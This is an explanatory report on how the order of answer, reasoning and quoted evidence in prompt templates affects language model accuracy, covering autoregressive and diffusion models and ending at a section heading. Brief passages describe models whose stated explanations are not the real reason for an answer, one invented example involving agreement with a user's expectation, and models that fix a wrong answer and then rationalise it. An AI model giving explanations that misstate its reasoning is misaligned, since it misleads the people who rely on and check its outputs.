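# How the order of answer and evidence in a prompt template changes what language models say

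## What is being compared when answer formats are compared?

A large language model is a computer program that replies to a question by continuing the text. The person asking can also specify the format of the reply, such as the answer first and then a defence of it, the working first and then the answer, or quotations from a document before anything else. The choice of format can change the answer itself. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) asked Anthropic's model Claude whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude answered correctly under the plain prompt but wrongly when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. One question put to one 2024 model proves little, but experiments on answer formats look for this kind of effect.

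### Tokens, prompts and two kinds of order

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, from left to right, and compute each token from those that already stand before it. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write this as

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

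Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a text of $L$ tokens, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The term for $x_i$ doesn't depend on any later token, so an explanation written after an answer is not an input to that answer.

Diffusion language models instead start from a reply made entirely of blanks and repeatedly predict all of it at once. At each step, they usually keep the tokens with the highest predicted probability and blank out the rest to predict again, so they may fix the last word of the reply before the first.

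A prompt is the text that a model receives. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt template as a function with one or more variables that are replaced by text or other media to make a prompt. Its example is "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}". Filling that slot with a thousand different tweets makes a thousand prompts from one template. In a comparison of answer formats, the question and any documents that fill the slots stay the same, while the template's wording around them changes.

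Input order is the order of the documents, question and instructions in the prompt, and output order is the order of the parts of the reply. The two are easy to confuse because advice about them often appears together. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends, in the same list, placing long documents above the question (input order) and asking the model to quote relevant passages before doing the rest of the task (output order).

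Models are commonly given evidence before they start writing but cite it after each claim. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with traceable sources. Of the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve the documents before the model starts to write. The most common citation style, found in 62% of the studies, places each reference directly after the claim it supports.

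Changing only the output order takes some care. The two prompts in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) come close to doing this. The "think-then-act" prompt calls for a reasoning trace and then the answer, while "decide-then-explain" calls for the same two parts in reverse order. The task description, answer format and scoring criteria are the same in both.

For a reasoning model, "output order" can only mean the order of the visible reply. OpenAI describes these models as using internal reasoning tokens before they produce a response. There may be a few hundred of these tokens or tens of thousands, and the developer who sends the request cannot read them. Developers can't always switch the reasoning off, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a request to do so. A reply that opens with its answer may therefore come after a long derivation that nobody outside the company sees. But it may not,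 since some of these models can also write visible text before they reason and between periods of reasoning.

### One question under four templates

An answer-first template makes the model state its conclusion before any reasoning or evidence. A reasoning-first template makes it write out its reasoning before the conclusion. The best-known kind is chain-of-thought prompting, which in its simplest form adds "let's think step by step" to the question. An evidence-first template makes the model quote or cite supporting material before it concludes. A heuristic template gives the model a rule of thumb or a fixed list of steps to follow.

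Suppose that a model receives this passage and question. Both are inventions, as are the prompts and replies in the table.

> (1) The last ferry to the island leaves at 18:40 from Monday to Friday. (2) On Saturdays and Sundays it leaves at 17:15. (3) Public holidays follow the Sunday timetable. (4) Bicycles travel free.
>
> Next Monday is a public holiday. Can someone who reaches the pier at 18:00 that day still catch a ferry to the island?

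| Template | Instruction added to the question | Invented reply (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | State the answer in the first sentence, then explain it. | No. Next Monday is a holiday, so the Sunday timetable applies and the last ferry leaves at 17:15. |
| Reasoning-first | Work the problem out first, then state the answer in the last sentence. | Next Monday is a holiday, and holidays follow the Sunday timetable. The last Sunday ferry leaves at 17:15, which is before 18:00. So the answer is no. |
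| Evidence-first | Copy the sentences that bear on the question, then state the answer. | "On Saturdays and Sundays it leaves at 17:15." "Public holidays follow the Sunday timetable." No. |
| Heuristic | Find the general rule. Look for an exception that covers this case. If there is one, apply it instead. | General rule: the last weekday ferry leaves at 18:40. Exception: holidays follow the Sunday timetable, so the last one leaves at 17:15. The exception applies. No. |

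The wording in real experiments is hardly more elaborate. For multiple-choice questions, Xie added "Please give out the correct option in the first sentence and then the logic" to one version of the prompt, and in the other told the model to "give out the reasoning logic first and then answer the question".

An answer-first reply gives an answer and then an explanation, whereas an answer-only reply gives just the answer, such as "No." Usage varies. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, use "answer-first baseline" for a direct answer with no reasoning shown, which is called answer-only here. Switching from answer-first to reasoning-first only reverses the order of the two parts. If a reasoning-first reply works better than an answer-only one, the improvement could come from the added text or from its placement before the answer.

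### Order and procedure, reasoning and evidence

Answer-first, evidence-first and heuristic templates should not be compared as three values of one variable. The first two specify the order of answer and evidence, while a heuristic template specifies a procedure that can be used with either order. For example, the last reply in the table could have opened with "No." and then gone through the rule and the exception.

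*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) examines a real case of such a mixture. STAR, a procedure that takes a problem through situation, task, action and result, sits inside a longer prompt that demanded the conclusion first. The main finding is that this order eliminated the procedure's benefit. Labelling the prompt only as "heuristic" would have left out the demand for the conclusion first, which caused the loss.

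Some procedures ask for answers at more than one point in the reply. Among the 24 templates in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026), one asks the model to break the question into sub-questions and answer those before the main one, which puts the conclusion last. Another asks for a draft answer, then a critique of the draft, then a refined answer. That reply counts as answer-first only if the draft is scored rather than the refined answer.

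If a heuristic template beats an answer-first template, the cause may be its steps, the later position of the answer, or both. Separating these effects requires an experiment that tests the same steps under both orders.

Neither "heuristic template" nor "evidence-first" has a standard definition, so the name alone does not show which format a prompt uses. The definition of "heuristic template" given above covers a one-line rule, a written plan and a ready-made outline for a type of problem. In *Retriever Portfolios* (2026), "evidence-first" means that the model should use what the retrieved passages state, fall back on general knowledge only if the passages do not help, and not contradict them. That prompt does not put a quotation before the answer, and it is a heuristic template by the definitions used here.

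A second confusion does more harm, because it concerns what the experiments actually tested. Reasoning is something the model derives. Evidence is something it takes from a source. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, give an example in which the two come apart neatly. A long text contains, at line 1,284, the remark that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. The question is who cannot eat brandade. The model has to reply in JSON, a data format made of named fields, with the supporting line numbers first and the answer second:

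`{"lines": [1284], "answer": "Stuart"}`

This is an evidence-first reply with no reasoning in it. Line 1,284 does not mention brandade, and the reply omits the step that connects the two: brandade contains fish, and vegans do not eat fish. A reasoning-first reply could spell out that step without pointing to any line.

Banerjee and colleagues wrote four prompts that vary reasoning and evidence separately: answer only, with reasoning, with cited lines, and with both. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) separates the two further. One of its prompts has the model reason over supplied evidence, while another supplies none and asks for four to six steps of reasoning from the model's own knowledge. The written trace and the supplied document can then disagree, and one can ask which of them the answer follows.

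Most experiments on output order move the reasoning. Fewer move quoted evidence. A result about one is at best a hint about the other.

### What counts as a better reply

Accuracy is the simplest outcome, because the final answer is either right or wrong. A reply is relevant if it answers the whole question and doesn't digress, which a person or another model has to judge. For example, "Public holidays follow the Sunday timetable" is true, but it doesn't answer the question from the passenger at the pier.

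Faithfulness has two meanings. One is source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied documents support the answer. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), a system for scoring models that answer from retrieved passages, calls this "answer faithfulness" and scores it separately from "answer relevance". It also scores "context relevance", which is whether the retrieved passages suit the question. Context relevance depends on the search, so changing the format of the reply will not improve it.

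Process faithfulness means that the stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. This depends on the model's computation, so readers cannot judge it from the document.

The ferry question shows how a reply can meet one criterion and fail another. "No, the last ferry on a public holiday leaves at 17:00" is accurate and relevant, but the passage gives no such time, so the reply fails on source faithfulness. Suppose instead that the passenger had added "I expect I'll have missed it", and that the model would have agreed whatever the timetable said. It replies "No", and cites the Sunday timetable and 17:15. The answer is correct and relevant, and the passage supports all of it, but the explanation is not the reason the model gave that answer. To find this out, one would have to change the timetable or remove the passenger's remark and see whether the answer changed, because the reply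 alone doesn't show it.

Models can answer correctly much more often than they support their answers well. Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant sentences in long texts and counted how often a model answered correctly, and how often it also cited the right lines. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 answered correctly 79% of the time and answered correctly with the right citations 73% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 28% and 8%. This joint score is stricter than source faithfulness as defined here, because a text may support an answer even when the model cites the wrong line. A correct citation also does not establish process faithfulness, and Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of faithful reasoning.

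### Why people ask for each order

Arguments for putting the conclusion first are mostly about helping readers. Yu and colleagues cite the Minto Pyramid, a business-writing convention that puts the conclusion before the arguments so that a busy reader gets it at once. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise tell the model to state the main point "clearly and early" and then develop it. Software can also impose this order. A program may require the fields of a JSON record in a fixed sequence, and if the field for a summary figure comes before the fields for the data behind it, the model has to write the figure first.

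Prompt engineers have usually advised the opposite, to let the model work the problem out before it answers, though this advice is now more qualified. Anthropic still suggests asking for step-by-step thought followed by a marked final answer, but as a fallback for when the model's built-in thinking is off. On several of its recent models, asking for written-out reasoning might trigger a refusal. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its older o-series reasoning models, calls "think step by step" unnecessary for them and sometimes a hindrance. Both companies still want the model to reason, but outside the visible reply. If it does, the reply can open with the answer, as the reader prefers, without going against the engineers' advice.

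People ask for evidence first when somebody will have to check the judgement, or when the document is long. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) recommends that a model marking student essays find the features that match a descriptor in the marking scheme, quote them, and only then assign the score. Anthropic's reason for quoting first with long documents is that it helps the model focus on the relevant parts and ignore the rest. The company was already testing the technique in *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023). One of its sample prompts, for questions about a company's annual filing, asks for short numbered quotations and tells the model to write "No relevant quotes" if there are none. Without that option, the model would tend to supply a quotation even if the document contained nothing useful.

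A fixed procedure appeals to people who want every case handled the same way. Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. For reasoning, however, it prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" because, it says, the model's own reasoning often goes beyond what a person would prescribe.

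## Why would the position of the answer matter to a model?

An autoregressive model that answers first has only the question to work from. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $r$ for the rationale, which is whatever reasoning the model writes out. Under an answer-first template, the model draws an answer from $p(a \mid q)$ and then a rationale from $p(r \mid q, a)$. Under a reasoning-first template, it draws a rationale from $p(r \mid q)$ and then an answer from $p(a \mid q, r)$. Many rationales can end in the same answer, so the chance of answer $a$ is a sum over all of them:

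$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes chain-of-thought prompting as an average over every possible rationale, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. A single reply contains only one rationale, and if that rationale is bad, the answer usually is too.

The position of the answer can matter because a language model only approximates a true probability distribution. In a true distribution, the order makes no difference. The probability of a rationale $r$ and an answer $a$ given a question $q$ is $p(a \mid q)\,p(r \mid q, a)$, which equals $p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, r)$, and summing either one over all rationales gives $p(a \mid q)$. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved the general version of this for tokens in any order in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. They also trained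 27 versions of GPT-2, a small older language model, on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward models predicted the text slightly better than the backward ones and far better than the scrambled ones, although in theory all three should have done equally well.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one symbol for the sum above and another for the probability of an answer given without thinking. A trained model can be good at one and poor at the other, which makes an effect of output order possible.

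### Two invented cases

The sum is easier to follow if there are only two kinds of rationale, sound and bad. Suppose that a word problem takes several steps of arithmetic, and that the model's direct answer is right 30% of the time. When it reasons first, it writes a sound rationale 80% of the time and then answers correctly in 98% of cases. After a bad rationale it is right in only 5%. Its overall accuracy is

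$$0.80 \times 0.98 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.794$$

or 79.4%, so reasoning first is a huge improvement.

Now take a question that the model can nearly always answer at once, with a direct accuracy of 90%. Its rationales are sound 85% of the time, and it answers correctly after 98% of the sound ones and 10% of the bad ones:

$$0.85 \times 0.98 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.848$$

Reasoning first now lowers accuracy from 90% to 84.8%, even though the rationales are sound more often than in the arithmetic case. Accuracy had less room to improve, and each bad rationale could lead the model to miss a question it would otherwise have got right.

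In general, let $d$ be the accuracy of the direct answer, $s$ the share of sound rationales, and $g$ and $b$ the accuracy after a sound and a bad one. Reasoning first wins when

$$s > \frac{d - b}{g - b}$$

In the arithmetic case, it does better if at least 27% of the rationales are sound. In the other case, at least 91% must be sound, and only 85% of the model's are.

*Why think step by step?* (2023) partly explains which questions have a high $d$, using experiments in which language models estimated how one variable depends on another. When the two variables had often appeared together in the training data, direct estimates were almost perfect, and step-by-step reasoning was frequently unnecessary. When direct estimates failed, they tended to be close to how common a value was overall, as if the question carried no information.

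### What the written steps add

The formula doesn't explain why a model that can work the problem out in writing is right only 30% of the time when it answers directly. The usual explanation is a limit on serial computation, meaning calculations that have to happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do an enormous number of calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can be done in sequence for each token.

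Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information in a transformer travels up the stack or forward to later tokens. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token back in. For example, to calculate (20 − 3 × 4) × 5, a model that answers first has to reach 40 in the single pass that produces the first digit. A model that reasons first can write "3 × 4 = 12", then "20 − 12 = 8", then "8 × 5 = 40", and each line needs only a shallow calculation because the previous result is already in the text.

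Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how many simple operations a model can perform in sequence to produce one token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest when each reads the longest text it can handle. Each token the model writes allows a new chain of up to that length. These bounds are only a loose guide to practice, since a trained network may use very few of the sequential steps available to it.

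There are also theorems about what written steps let a transformer compute. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can directly solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. With $T$ written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, transformers still can't solve some basic problems, such as finding whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another. These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, which training might not find.

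Experiments show that written reasoning helps more when a problem takes more steps, as expected. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, sorted problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, by the number of calculations they need. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B solved 54% of the one-step problems but only 18% of those with four to six steps. With written reasoning, it solved more than 90% of each group.

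This argument applies better to reasoning than to quoted evidence. A quotation also adds tokens, and so more passes through the network, but it copies text that the model could already read. The only new result it records is which sentence the model chose as relevant.

### Models that can print the answer first and fill it in last

Diffusion language models can be used to test this account. If an answer-first template hurts performance because the model fixes its answer before it has reasoned, then a diffusion model, which can leave the answer blank until the end, should lose little performance even when the answer must come first.

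*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealised diffusion model can solve every problem that a transformer with chain-of-thought can, provided it can choose which blanks to fill first. If it fills them in random order and still predicts each one perfectly, it must be able to predict the final answer directly from the question, so it can solve only problems that a single pass could solve.

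Yu and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2026 with three models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B is autoregressive, LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model trained from scratch, and Dream-7B is a diffusion model built from the weights of an autoregressive one. They tested each model on GSM8K, the competition problems of Math500, and a new test called ReasonOrderQA, asking for the reasoning first in one condition and the answer first in the other.

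ReasonOrderQA has 1,000 problems. In each one, a few numbers are hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42", and the model must use them to compute the value of a formula. The model replies with the keys it found, then its reasoning, then the answer. The answer-first prompt reverses this order, so both the retrieved evidence and the reasoning come after the answer. In GSM8K and Math500, only the reasoning moves.

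On GSM8K, answering first lowered Qwen's score by 67 percentage points, Dream's by 46 and LLaDA's by 2. On ReasonOrderQA, the drops were 62, 16 and 12 points. This is roughly what the account predicts, since Qwen, the autoregressive model, lost the most on both.

The abstract calls its headline figure of 67% a relative drop, but the paper's own figures only make sense if it is a gap in percentage points. Qwen scored about 23% on GSM8K when it answered first. A relative drop of 67% would put its reasoning-first score at about 70%, but Kurtulush measured the same model at 91.1% with reasoning and 23.1% without. A fall from about 90% to 23% is 67 points, or a relative drop of 74%. On ReasonOrderQA, Qwen fell from 91.8% to 29.4%, which is already a relative drop of 68%. The abstract's 14% limit for diffusion models is also too low, since LLaDA's score on ReasonOrderQA fell from 69.0% to 57.3%,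 a relative drop of 17%.

The two low scores are nearly the same, although Kurtulush's 23.1% comes from answer-only replies and the 23% from Yu and colleagues comes from answers followed by an explanation. The explanation made no visible difference to accuracy, as one would expect if text written after the answer cannot affect it.

Yu and colleagues recorded the step, out of 256, at which LLaDA had filled in every token of its answer. Using the answer-first prompt at four levels of difficulty, they compared LLaDA's usual order, which fills in the most confident tokens first, with a strict left-to-right order.

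| Level | Formula | Step at which the answer is complete: most confident tokens first | Step at which the answer is complete: left to right | Correct answers, most confident tokens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | 99% |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | about 55% |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | about 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | 1 of 109 |

So LLaDA does produce harder answers later. Yu and colleagues infer that the delay protects accuracy by letting the reasoning settle first, but that inference is less certain than the delay itself. The D4 answers came latest and were nearly all wrong. At D3, the correct answers arrived after about 30 steps on average, well before the typical answer at that level. On Math500, where the problems are more like those people ask, the answer was complete after 49 to 73 steps, in the first third of the process.

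### What the comparison between models leaves open

Besides filling in tokens in different orders, Qwen, Dream and LLaDA had different training data, training objectives and later tuning. In this experiment, Qwen could also generate up to 512 tokens, while LLaDA was limited to 256. Like LLaDA, Dream can fill in the answer last, but its GSM8K score still fell by 46 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to Dream's autoregressive origins. That is plausible, but if they are right, a model's training matters at least as much as the order in which it fills in tokens. With only one model of each kind, the experiment can't separate these two effects.

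The left-to-right runs are more useful here because they keep LLaDA's weights the same. On ReasonOrderQA, answering first lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 16.8 points when it filled in blanks from left to right, compared with 11.7 points when it filled in the most confident tokens first. That difference is real and in the expected direction, but it is only 5 points, while the losses of LLaDA and Qwen differ by about 50. Forcing LLaDA to go from left to right doesn't make it an autoregressive model, because it still predicts all the later blanks at every step and may use those predictions. Even so, most of the gap between the two models remains unexplained. Filling in blanks at random reduced the loss to 9.0 points, though accuracy was lower under both prompts, so holding back uncertain tokens can't be the whole reason LLaDA loses so little.

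Another problem is that LLaDA scored only about 55% on GSM8K in this experiment, whichever order the prompt asked for. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave the same model room for 512 tokens. It scored 77% with reasoning and, on a smaller set of questions, 46% when answering directly. The settings differ in other ways too, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. But LLaDA's scores in the two orders might be only 2 points apart because it benefited little from its reasoning in either order, not because it benefited fully in both.

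### Answers that settle before the reasoning

There is direct evidence that diffusion models often settle on an answer early, even when the reasoning comes before it in the text. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that models able to fill in tokens in any order often produced a wrong answer first and then a rationale for it. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that in 24% of LLaDA's correct GSM8K replies, the right answer was already the leading prediction by the halfway point. The share rose to 76% when they placed "Answer:" at the end of the blank reply before generation began. A leading prediction can still change, and these figures exclude replies that settled early on a wrong answer.

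Yeom and colleagues counted only tokens that the model had permanently fixed. In their GSM8K runs, the reasoning always appeared before the answer in the text, but LLaDA fixed the answer before the middle of the reasoning in 16% of replies. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, an instruction meant to make the model reason first, raised this to 25%.

They then restricted LLaDA to filling in blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost one, which forces the reasoning to come first. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.2% with the step-by-step prompt, and from 76.9% to 82.5% with a prompt that specified only the form of the final sentence. With the second prompt, the restriction corrected 60% of the errors in which the answer had come first, but only 16% of other errors. This doesn't prove why the restriction helps, because the early answers weren't assigned at random, and harder questions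 might produce both early answers and correctable errors.

In Yu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the effect depended on output length. With 256 tokens, LLaDA wrote 80% of its reasoning after fixing the answer, and the restriction added 9.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it wrote only 2% afterwards, and the restriction added 0.4 points. Dream rarely wrote reasoning after its answer at any length but still gained between 2 and 5 points, so late reasoning can't explain all of the gains.

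A model that fills in its most confident tokens first can write an answer before the steps the answer depends on, because it can assign high confidence to a token whose inputs it hasn't yet worked out. Kim and No (2026) demonstrated this with long addition in *The Confidence Shortcut*. In 4,999 + 3,001, the leading digit looks like a 7, because 4 + 3 = 7, but a carry from the last column passes through two columns of nines and makes it an 8. Kim and No gave LLaDA-8B 200 sums in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns. The model got 8.5% of them wrong when it filled in the most confident digits first, but got them all right when it was made to start with the units and work upwards.

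They also trained tiny models from scratch on addition. When one standard model generated tokens in order of confidence, it got 0.8% of the sums with the longest carries wrong. A training method that favours the model's own confident order raised that error rate to 9.2%. Both models solved every sum when they followed the order of the carries. The mechanism that Yu and colleagues describe, in which low confidence delays the answer until the reasoning is ready, therefore works only when the model has low confidence in the right tokens.

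*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compares free and left-to-right generation order in diffusion models more generally. Free order was competitive when a model had one attempt per problem but fell behind when it had several. The problems solved with free order were largely a subset of those solved with left-to-right order. Evidently, these models can leave the answer until last but often don't use that freedom well.

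### Delaying the answer on purpose

The cleanest test keeps the model and prompt the same and changes only when the answer may appear. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option problems, with space for reasoning and one blank for the answer's letter. They prevented the model from filling that blank until about halfway through generation. As a control, they delayed a reasoning token for the same period, choosing one the model would otherwise have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

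Delaying the answer raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0%, while delaying the reasoning token raised it to just 87.5%. Dream scored 55.3% with no delay, 69.7% with the answer delayed and 55.8% with the reasoning token delayed. A later variant of LLaDA gained about as much as the original. This is good evidence that the timing of the answer affects accuracy, at least when a blank is reserved for it. But the blank changes the models' behaviour. LLaDA filled it in after about 2% of the steps, compared with 23% in its ordinary replies to MATH-500, so the experiment may have caused some of the early answering that the delay corrected.

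Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, 500 real-world claims with the relevant evidence and asked for a true-or-false verdict and a short justification. LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps whichever part the prompt put first. The order made little difference to its accuracy, which was 86.2% with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary autoregressive model, gained the same 2.8 points from putting the justification first, so on this task it was no more sensitive to the order than LLaDA.

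Devasier then kept the verdict blank until LLaDA had written a set share of the justification. A delay of 25% had no effect, but accuracy fell to 79.2% at 50% and 71.9% at 90%. LLaDA often had the right verdict early and reversed it as errors built up in the justification. This closely resembles the second invented case, in which a good direct answer gives way to an unreliable rationale.

Devasier's other tests supply rough values for the formula. When LLaDA had a justification written by a person, its verdict was right 97.1% of the time. When it had one that it had written itself around a deliberately wrong verdict, it was right 57.3% of the time. If 86.2% is the accuracy of the direct answer, putting the justification first pays off only when

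$$s > \frac{0.862 - 0.573}{0.971 - 0.573} \approx 0.73$$

so about 73% of the justifications would have to be as good as the human ones. The 71.9% that LLaDA scored after the longest delay corresponds to a share of about 37%. Real justifications come in more than two grades, so these are estimates of scale and no more.

The two delay experiments both used LLaDA-8B, started from an accuracy of about 86%, and included a delay to roughly the halfway point. Accuracy rose 3 points on arithmetic and fell 7 points on fact verification. The difference in task is the most likely reason, since a sum depends on its intermediate results while a verdict on supplied evidence may need none. But the arithmetic replies had 280 tokens for reasoning and the fact-verification justifications had about 48, and the tighter limit may have made the justifications worse. Running both tasks at the same length would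 show how much of the difference in results is due to the task.

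## Does answering first make a model less accurate?

Answering first makes a model far less accurate at arithmetic. On most other tasks tested, it changes accuracy by only a few percentage points, and sometimes improves it. These results are for autoregressive models that write no hidden reasoning before they reply. Nearly all the results come from experiments that changed the position of the reasoning rather than of quoted evidence.

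Few experiments change only the order. Most work on chain-of-thought prompting compares reasoning-first replies with answer-only ones, so its relevance here depends on whether an answer-only reply is a fair substitute for an answer-first one.

### Arithmetic

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of order in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed eight solved problems before each new question. In the standard version, each solved problem showed only its answer. In the chain-of-thought version, a few sentences of working led up to the answer, and the model followed the same pattern for the new question. The chain-of-thought version more than doubled the share of GSM8K problems that the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models solved.

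To find out why, they altered the solved examples and tested two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. One version showed only an equation before each answer. Another showed a row of dots as long as the equation, which gives the model extra tokens but no intermediate results. A third showed the full working after the answer, where it should still help if its only benefit is to activate relevant knowledge. On GSM8K, the dots and the working after the answer did about as well as no working at all, and the equation didn't help much. For the working to help, the models apparently had to write the steps in words before the answer.

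Newer models also lose accuracy when plain instructions tell them to answer first. Yu and colleagues told models either to reason carefully and then give the number, or to give the number first and put the reasoning under a heading below it. The answer-first prompt also banned any text before the word "Answer:", but that formatting rule is unlikely to explain much of the 67 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost on GSM8K.

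*ChainLM* (2024) reports a much smaller gap, with 68.7% on GSM8K when the answer comes first and 76.8% when it comes last. The answer-first score looks too high. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested 13 models with their built-in thinking switched off, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. When told to answer immediately and then justify the answer, they scored between 14% and 60% on GSM8K, all below the 2024 result. Perhaps some of the *ChainLM* replies contained working before the answer that was scored. Sin and colleagues checked for this in the ten open-weight models, and in every test at least 99.6% of replies had a readable answer before the justification.

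They also let the three commercial models think briefly before giving the same answer-first reply. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, rose from 50–60% to 94–98%. So the models could solve most of the problems they had missed when they had to answer without thinking first.

### Is an answer-only reply a fair substitute?

Asking a model to explain its answer afterward can change the answer, even though the explanation itself can't, because the prompt already contains the instruction when the model generates the answer. The model draws its answer $a$ from $p(a \mid q, \delta)$, where $q$ is the question and $\delta$ is the instruction.

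Sin and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a prompt that ended "State the final answer immediately" with one that added "and justify your answer". Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 99 of 117 comparisons across 13 models and nine benchmarks. They report an average relative gain of 15.6%, but this average gives a lot of weight to tests on which the models score close to zero. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.4% to 10.7%, a relative gain of more than 140% but a rise of only about 6 points. The median change over all 117 comparisons works out to about 1.4 points. A few changes were much larger, such as 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

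Sin and colleagues suggest that a model already computes some of what the justification will need while it is producing the answer. In a follow-up with three models, accuracy was about 1 to 3 points lower when the prompt asked for a summary or a confidence statement after the answer instead of a justification. That fits their explanation, but the differences are small, and other wordings might work as well as asking for a justification.

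Answer-only replies are therefore a reasonable substitute for answer-first ones, though they make answering first look slightly worse than it is. The bigger problem is that a model may give an explanation without being asked. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate problems in microeconomics, with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The sentence raised accuracy by about 6 points, from 49% to 56%. But 58% of the replies to the shorter prompt also contained an explanation, compared with 93% when the prompt asked for one.

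The request added an explanation to only about a third of the replies. If that was its only effect, those replies must have gained about 18 points on average (6.2 divided by 0.345). That assumption may be wrong. The experiment also can't measure the effect of order, because Akimitsu's prompt doesn't specify where the explanation should go. But it does show that a "direct answer" baseline can contain a lot of reasoning, which can hide most of the difference between answering with and without an explanation.

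### Logic, knowledge and common sense

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of where reasoning helps. Its authors searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a computer program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

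Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They checked that the direct prompts produced early answers, and they adjusted the answer extraction to each model and dataset. Reasoning added as much as 67 points on GSM8K and 42 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It added little or nothing on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

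The divide also appears within MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. As much as 95% of the gain there came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

Tasks that take several steps don't always benefit from reasoning before answering. MuSiQue asks questions that require combining several facts, and reasoning brought no overall improvement on it. On StrategyQA, which was designed around questions that need breaking down, reasoning helped 10 of the 14 models. Sprague and colleagues explain the difference by separating planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, 48 people is an overstatement by 20%. Writing $1.2x = 48$ is planning, and working out that $x = 40$ is execution. When models wrote a formal plan and then answered immediately, they lost most of the benefit of reasoning. They regained it when they worked through the plan step by step,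 and a conventional program that executed the plan usually did better still.

*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example. Models had to classify items by applying a numerical formula whose parameters were in the prompt. They did no better than guessing when they answered without first working through the formula, but when they reasoned first, their answers were as accurate as their explanations, which were nearly perfect.

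These results come from older models and simple prompts, and trained reasoning seems to help more widely. Sin and colleagues found that, with the same answer-first prompt, brief thinking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on GPQA from 44% to 59% and GPT-5.4-Mini's from 45% to 68%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gains were 22 and 29 points. Both tests mix calculation with recall, so these gains don't show that recall improved.

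### The same questions in both orders

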